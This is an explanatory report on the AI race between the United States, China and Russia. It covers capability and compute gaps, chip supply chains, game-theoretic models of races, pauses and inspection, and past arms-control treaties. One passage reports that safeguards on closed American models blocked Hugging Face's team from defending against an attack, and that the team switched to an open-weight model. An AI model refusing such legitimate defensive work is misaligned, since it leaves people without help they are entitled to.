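# Rivalry over advanced AI between the United States, China and Russia, and whether international rules can bind developers who stay outside them

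## The rivals and the terms of the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training of their successors. Companies in the United States and China lead this work, and Russia is trying not to depend on either country. A common argument against international rules for frontier AI is that a government that slows its own developers may lose the lead to a rival that does not. Any government can make this argument. If American officials expect China to keep going, they will see slowing down as a disadvantage. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so both countries may build faster than either would have chosen alone.

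The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) openly starts from the premise that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On 24 September 2026, a few hours before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Later that day, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of ensuring "that development of AI is always under human control". Roytburg (2026) reports both remarks in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi's remark is more cautious but contains no offer to slow down, and one of his main requests that week was for looser American controls on advanced chips.

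Companies make the argument too. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warns that in a close race governments may hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". It proposes a longer American lead, secured partly by tighter chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that remedy because it competes with Chinese developers. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which gives a reason to doubt that the race leaves no choice. Still, one company slowing itself is a less demanding test than a government slowing all its developers. The strength of the argument also depends on the size of a country's lead, since a country that is a year ahead can delay for longer without being overtaken than one that is a month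 ahead.

### Who builds frontier AI

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models. Chinese capability is spread across more companies. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts this dispersion as a strength, because China would remain at the frontier if one or two companies failed. It also means that a Chinese regulator would have to supervise dozens of firms, compared with a handful for an American regulator.

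American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, though Anthropic says some now hold back their best work. Russia's main developers are the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, and neither is close to the leaders.

### How far apart the models are

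Published figures for the gap between American and Chinese models range from about 3% to nine months. They measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The most recent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines many benchmarks into one index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on 8 December 2026. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from how the index is weighted. It now gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions, which developers cannot train on, and 55% to complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on both. But some of the change is real, because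 in little more than a month of new releases the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

Other estimates from 2026 had suggested that the United States and China were close to parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the Stanford AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

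Small percentage gaps make the follower look closer than it is, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines many benchmarks into a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on this scale. Leading models score above 150, so eight points is only about 5%, but it corresponds to four months of progress.

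The time lag is therefore the more useful measure. On the same index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag that Chinese developers might face at up to nine months.

Tests of a single dangerous skill are consistent with this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test, shown in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave models a known software flaw and measured how often they could turn it into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*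 (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, less than half the 76.2% average for the top American models.

By December, however, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October, a lag of about four months.

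A reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026 is roughly four to nine months, with signs that it grew in the autumn. All these tests cover only models that developers have released or given to testers, so they do not measure any lead that a company keeps inside its own laboratory.

### Who holds the compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

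The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Epoch AI added up the performance of AI chip clusters by location and found that about three-quarters of the world total was in the United States in May 2025 and 15% was in China. All other countries, including Russia, shared the remaining tenth or so.

Epoch AI's later estimates allow a rough check. They put worldwide sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. A summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, or roughly a third of the country's compute. China would then have had about two million in all, or 10 to 12% of the world total. That share depends on the smuggling estimate, which ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

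Counting compute by owner gives another result. Epoch AI tracked purchases of chips from five makers, including Huawei, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. This method counts an American company's data centre abroad as American, whereas counting by location treats it as foreign. The owners and the frontier developers are not all the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than four million H100-equivalents at that time. Huxiu cites an estimate for the end of 2026 that puts OpenAI's compute alone at the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's.

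Explanations differ for why Chinese models are still only months behind. Anthropic credits Chinese talent as well as loopholes in the chip rules and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put more weight on efficiency, since Chinese firms have learned to do more with less hardware. The difference matters for policy because stricter enforcement could close loopholes but could not stop Chinese firms from using more efficient methods.

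### The chip supply chain

The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the first stage in making them. AMD is its main rival, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

The next requirement is a lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese chipmakers cannot obtain EUV machines, so they print fine patterns by passing the silicon through DUV machines several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

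Fabrication plants make the chips, using these machines and hundreds of other processes. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Samsung in South Korea can also make advanced chips, and SMIC is the main Chinese manufacturer. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of this memory. Anthropic says China's inability to make it at scale further limits the country's chip output.

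Finally, an operator installs tens of thousands of the chips in a data centre with networking, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on such sites in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). China is best placed at this step because it has cheap and plentiful power, while American builders face crowded grids, slow permits and local opposition.

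American and allied companies thus control every step before the data centre. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Meituan's model is evidence that Chinese chips are good enough to train on, but China has too few of them.

### Kinds of rule

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which may be unwritten and need not have legal force. A voluntary commitment is an explicit promise that its maker can drop without breaking the law. One example is the accord on AI that technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, which Compton described in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A binding treaty is an agreement between states that each accepts as law. It binds those states, which must then make their own companies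 comply, but it does not bind a hold-out, meaning a state that refuses to join or later leaves. Verification is the set of methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement.

An export control is a national rule that forbids sending specified goods, software or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. A country can impose one without its rivals' consent, but the control limits only what a rival can buy and leaves it free to use what it already has as it likes.

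In official American texts, "Super Intelligence" now means AI in general. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence", in one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

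So the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold will cover AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, China also accepted the term. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, was using the researchers' sense when he called in December for a ban on superintelligence. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that statutes and existing contracts still use "AI", and some agencies mix the two terms on a single page.

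### Developers outside an agreement

A non-aligned developer is a company or state programme that an agreement does not bind, because its government has not joined or because it evades the rules. The term does not refer to whether the developer's AI systems are aligned with human values. It covers four quite different cases.

The most obvious developers outside international rules are a rival power's laboratories. If the United States and its allies agreed on limits among themselves, those limits would not bind the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies are large and well known, and they answer to a government that could sign a treaty, so an agreement with Beijing would cover them all at once. Without a treaty, export controls can reduce the number of chips they buy but cannot make them test a model before releasing it.

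A treaty between the United States and China would not bind a company in a third country, such as Mistral AI in France, unless that country joined too. Export controls aimed at China would not apply to it either. But such a company depends on the same few chip suppliers as other developers, and the governments that control those suppliers could attach conditions to each sale.

Further signatures do not help against a secret programme inside a member state, because that state has already signed. Export controls do little if the programme runs on chips that the state made at home or bought before the rules began. Inspectors would have to find the covert compute, meaning the chips that a party has hidden from the others, within the response window, which is the time a country has to act after a rival begins to advance in secret and before the advance becomes decisive. The highest figure in Epoch's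 range for smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest, which suggests how poorly outsiders count hidden hardware.

Anyone who runs or alters an open-weight model is also hard to regulate, since this may be a criminal group or a single programmer with no large data centre to inspect and no frontier training to limit. UK AISI notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it after release. A rule can therefore work only on the original developer, before release, and that developer may be in a country that has not accepted the rule.

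Such a rule would also hurt defenders. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the Security Council that when his company came under attack in the summer of 2026, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them to defend it. According to Roytburg, the team turned to an open-weight model from China.

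## Models of races and partial agreements

If rivalry makes developers careless, the damage should depend on how far ahead the leader is and how much each side minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts both factors into a short mathematical model that later researchers have extended. Such a model can show which assumptions a prediction rests on, but it cannot predict what the United States or China will do.

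### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

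A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses:

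s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety. Doubling the lead therefore raises safety as much as halving the enmity, until safety reaches its maximum.

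Adding teams raises the risk of disaster when all the teams know each other's capability. The only difference in capability that affects the risk is the gap between the first and second teams, which tends to shrink as more teams join. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared disaster risks when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give risks of 0%, 33% and 42%, respectively.

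A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' is reluctant to cut corners because it cannot tell whether doing so would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team's capability is public, even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

The order of the last two cases can reverse. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

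These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) criticised that assumption and added luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage, at a rate called decisiveness. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its value in the original model, min(1, Δ/e).

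The advice about information depends on how much luck affects the race. When luck matters more, a small advantage does less to decide the outcome, so states gain less by cutting corners and have less reason to panic if they learn they are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6.

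The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its 40, so better information might have slowed the build-up. In 1957, by contrast, new information sped up the race. The launch of Sputnik showed Washington that the race was close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had allowed to drift. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

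Frontier AI falls between the private and public cases, because each country can test the models that the other's laboratories have released, but not those they are holding back. Whether more openness would calm this race depends on whether a lead of a few months would decide it, which nobody knows.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which the losing state can cause a disaster, for example during a failed test. Each state then invests less in safety, because doing so slows it down just as much but it can now control only part of the risk.

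### Laggards that gamble

In both of these models, states choose their safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the race unfolds over time. In each period, a state can deploy its current technology or wait until it understands that technology better. Deploying the most powerful version the state can build improves its chance of winning but carries the greatest risk.

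A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits. A hostile and fairly capable one may deploy at once, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. If the laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance with a technology it understands better, and the total risk may fall. In Armstrong's formula, by contrast, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. The results differ because a laggard in the later model can win from behind.

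Policies meant to hold a rival back, such as export controls, reduce the danger if they push the rival out of contention, but may increase it if they leave the rival behind and still in the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from this, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than managing the gap between rivals.

They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Above that level, the laggard can hold back. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore encourage more reckless deployment and raise the total risk. A large enough improvement would still reduce it.

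### How many countries stay out

An agreement changes the race only if countries join it and stay in. There is no world government to make them do so, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members keep to it because they would be worse off if they left. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many members such a treaty can sustain.

In the simplest version of Barrett's model, a country that restrains itself loses c, and every country gains b from its restraint, whether or not it is a member. A country that restrains itself alone ends up worse off, because c is larger than b. In a group of k members, each gains kb and loses c, so the group needs at least c/b members to break even. The number of members in the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. If one member left a coalition of that size, restraint would leave the others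 worse off and they would give it up, so the leaver would lose too. A member could gain by leaving a larger coalition, because it would save c and lose only b while the others continued their restraint. Barrett requires a strict gain, so he adds one more member when c/b is a whole number.

With five countries, c = 4 and b = 3, the ratio c/b is 1.33, so two countries join and three stay out. Each member gets 2 and each outsider gets 6. A third country would get only 5 by joining, so it prefers to stay out. If all five restrained themselves, each would get 11, for a total of 55, compared with 22 under the treaty.

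With 150 countries and the same costs and benefits, still only two would join, although full membership would give each country a payoff of 446. If c were 149 and b were 1, all 150 would join, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can attract very wide membership only when there is little to gain from it.

That conclusion assumes that countries are identical and that benefits change linearly with restraint. Economists have since found conditions under which large coalitions can hold even when the gains are large. For frontier AI, the first assumption is the more misleading one. An agreement with only two members would be a poor result if 150 countries built frontier models, but it would cover most of the problem if those members were the United States and China.

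A treaty can also change the payoffs through penalties or rewards. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when the prize for coming first is high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

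### When one developer is enough

The outsiders in Barrett's model free-ride on the members' efforts, but they cannot undo what the members have achieved. AI may be different, because a single developer could cause a disaster no matter how careful the others were.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 27.1% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If an agreement cuts the risk from two of them to 1% each, the total risk falls to 11.8%, most of which comes from the developer outside the agreement.

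However, the outsider may cut its own precautions if it sees a chance to overtake the members. If its risk doubles to 20%, the total risk becomes 21.6%, and the agreement removes 5.5 percentage points of risk instead of 15.3. The agreement would increase total risk only if the outsider's risk rose above about 26%.

Members could still refuse a helpful agreement if they had to give up too much. If each considered restraint as bad as ten points of risk, it would sign in the first case and refuse in the second. A partial agreement is thus easier to reach if members lose little by restraint, or if they can stop the outsider from speeding up.

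### Inspection and security

Members also need to know that the others are keeping the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this need helps to explain why arms control is so rare. As Gan summarises their argument in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the transparency needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

This could happen with inspections of AI data centres. An inspector who can confirm that the chips are not training a frontier model may also learn where the centre gets its power, how its owner protects it and what the chips have been used for. A hostile government could use that knowledge for sabotage or theft. Keeping inspectors outside would protect this information, but they could not then reassure anyone about what the chips are doing.

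The parties need inspections that reveal cheating in time without making the inspected side much easier to attack. If one side needs to see more to be reassured than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off under restraint. The weaker side may find this problem harder because it has more to fear from an attack.

Two rivals could also learn from inspections that they are nearly level. This does little harm while an agreement holds, but if the agreement collapses, they enter the race with public knowledge of each other's position, the condition Emery-Xu and colleagues found most dangerous when small leads are decisive.

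### Gan's model of a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a pause between two rivals could last. A leader and a follower are both working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of capability from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

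If the leader stops, the follower gains less from diffusion every month, because less remains to copy. It has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Let a be the follower's monthly progress from its own research, G the gap at the moment the leader stops and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the time to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

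A follower that had been keeping pace was G/(a + δG) months behind, which is always less than T, so a leader that halts stays ahead for more months than it led by. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Those two numbers fit the model only if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes a long pause under inspection, and worked backwards to the share that diffusion must supply. The six-month lag at least falls within the estimated Chinese lag of four to nine months.

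#### Why the response window shrinks

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. The danger is that the follower restarts in secret. The leader's window to respond then lasts until the follower reaches the level where the leader paused, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work.

A pause on research does not stop either country from installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research capacity doubles every 12 months as a result. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more hardware to close the same gap, and the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap had not changed.

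#### When cooperation stops paying

Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other side does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other pulls ahead. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other side restarts and both get 1.0.

A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught. When the chance of discovery is about 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as honesty. That is a low standard for detection, because a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Gan notes that governments wanting better odds would need more inspection.

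A shorter window makes even 32% harder to reach, since inspectors must work faster. But neither country will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains from the pause (2.5 − 1.0). At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough inspection only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the inspection needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, so cooperation can no longer be sustained even if nobody has cheated.

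The date moves a long way when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
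| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace, up from 13% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the case with cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is close to the end of a planned 36-month pause. After that, a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

#### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. He took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, along with two other assumptions: that going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, and that the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. He chose the payoffs, the burden of monitoring, the growth of compute and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The model then calculates how the follower's catch-up time changes as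 chips accumulate. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore more robust than any of the dates, and it holds in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

The assumption about the follower's strength is especially doubtful. In the main example, the follower's own research needs only 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States in 2025. On Gan's assumptions, a follower with 18% of the leader's compute could do research at 42% of the leader's pace, and cooperation would be supportable for only 2.5 months. A single company such as DeepSeek has far less compute, which is closer to Gan's example. But a secret state programme could pool chips from many companies, and an agreement would have to guard against that.

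It is also doubtful how much the follower would gain by cheating. If it cheats from the first day and the leader waits until the 36-month pause ends, the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But the leader still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, because it has far more compute. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it for military or political gain.

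The payoffs also imply less danger than the scenario from which Gan took his other inputs. In that scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. Racing would be so dangerous that a leader that discovered cheating at the start of the pause would prefer to wait. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and no amount of inspection would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

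Gan also simulated a leader that restrains itself while the follower races. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when both have their most dangerous systems. A 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers it to 29%. But if the follower still poses a danger after the leader reaches the final stage, the pause only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%.

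### Which game the rivals are playing

Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by advancing while the other holds back. In a stag hunt, each country does best when both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

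The two games require different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties must detect cheating and respond to it. In a stag hunt, they mainly need reassurance, which modest inspection or public statements might provide. Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both games, so the parties could still end up racing in a stag hunt.

Beliefs about danger can turn one game into the other. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when only one country advances. If that chance were above 34%, his formula would value a successful secret advance at less than 2.5, making honest restraint the better choice. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore be playing different games under the same treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

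A simpler model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion without a full set of payoffs. In this model, an agreement is more stable the less a country would improve its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a country that breaks it loses that benefit.

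#### States as single actors

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker, although companies build the systems. The Δ in Armstrong's formula is the gap to the nearest rival, and the nearest rivals of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another. If those companies are only weeks apart, competition among them could keep their safety low even if China were far behind. An agreement between the United States and China would remove that pressure only if it also limited how the American companies compete. The companies may feel less enmity towards one another than governments do, which would reduce the effect of competition on safety.

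Gan acknowledges that his game does not solve for laboratories and governments together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a symmetric race between two players but concedes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

Governments must also agree on terms before they can enforce them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, James Fearon shows that an agreement is easier to enforce when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each side has more to lose from a breakdown. But this also encourages each side to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for years. The length of a long AI pause could therefore make it difficult to negotiate, even though it would also give governments more reason to comply.

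#### Agreements with outsiders

Two-player models cannot represent a country outside the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines such a case without a formal model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute used to train any one AI system, while countries with less capability stay outside. He expects the members to press these countries to join, but designs the agreement to survive if some do not.

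Finke's main safeguard is a right to withdraw. He imagines an outsider that was well behind but now has enough chips to train a system at the cap, and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends a four-month notice period. Members could then leave the agreement before the outsider was ready to train. That is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had longer notice periods.

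The calculation assumes that members notice construction when it begins and that the outsider does not already have a suitable data centre. If either assumption fails, four months is too long. A shorter period would protect members better against outsiders, but it would let any member leave sooner, giving the others less time to respond.

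## Earlier treaties and the states that cheated or stayed out

Governments have often tried to limit dangerous technology by agreement, and some agreements lasted much better than others. These cases show how a treaty held or broke, but seldom what would have happened without it.

### A rival that left openly

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The members scrapped dozens of ships and built almost no battleships for more than a decade. They competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number.

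Japan came to resent its smaller share. When the other members refused it an equal one, it gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended for every member two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. It hid the work behind screens, and foreign navies underestimated the ship. Even so, the Yamato did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. With AI, other countries would have much less time to respond, since a developer can build a frontier data centre in months.

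The United States, Britain and France prepared for Japan to build warships without treaty limits. In 1936 they signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but let them exceed it if a country outside the treaty did, and in 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The treaty also lowered the limit on guns from 16 inches to 14, but would restore the 16-inch limit if Japan stayed out. The Americans switched their next battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain needed its ships sooner and had already ordered 14-inch guns, so its ships carried the smaller guns.

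### A member that cheated in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the site. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

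President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not force the United States to give up weapons it still wanted. But it gave the Soviet Union cover for a secret weapons program that other members had no means of detecting. Finke notes that no member has ever withdrawn from the convention, and a state that can cheat unnoticed has little reason to. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States.

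### Hold-outs from the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Experts commonly believe Israel had nuclear weapons before the treaty existed. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993 and reversed that decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members do not recognise its withdrawal, but their refusal has not affected its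 arsenal.

The inspections have a better record. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Some came close, including Iraq, which ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, the IAEA obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

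### Whether the treaty changed anyone's plans

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not deserve the credit, because states choose whether to join. Suppose ten of 100 states want nuclear weapons. If those ten stay out and the other 90 join, no member will build a bomb, even though the treaty changed no state's plans.

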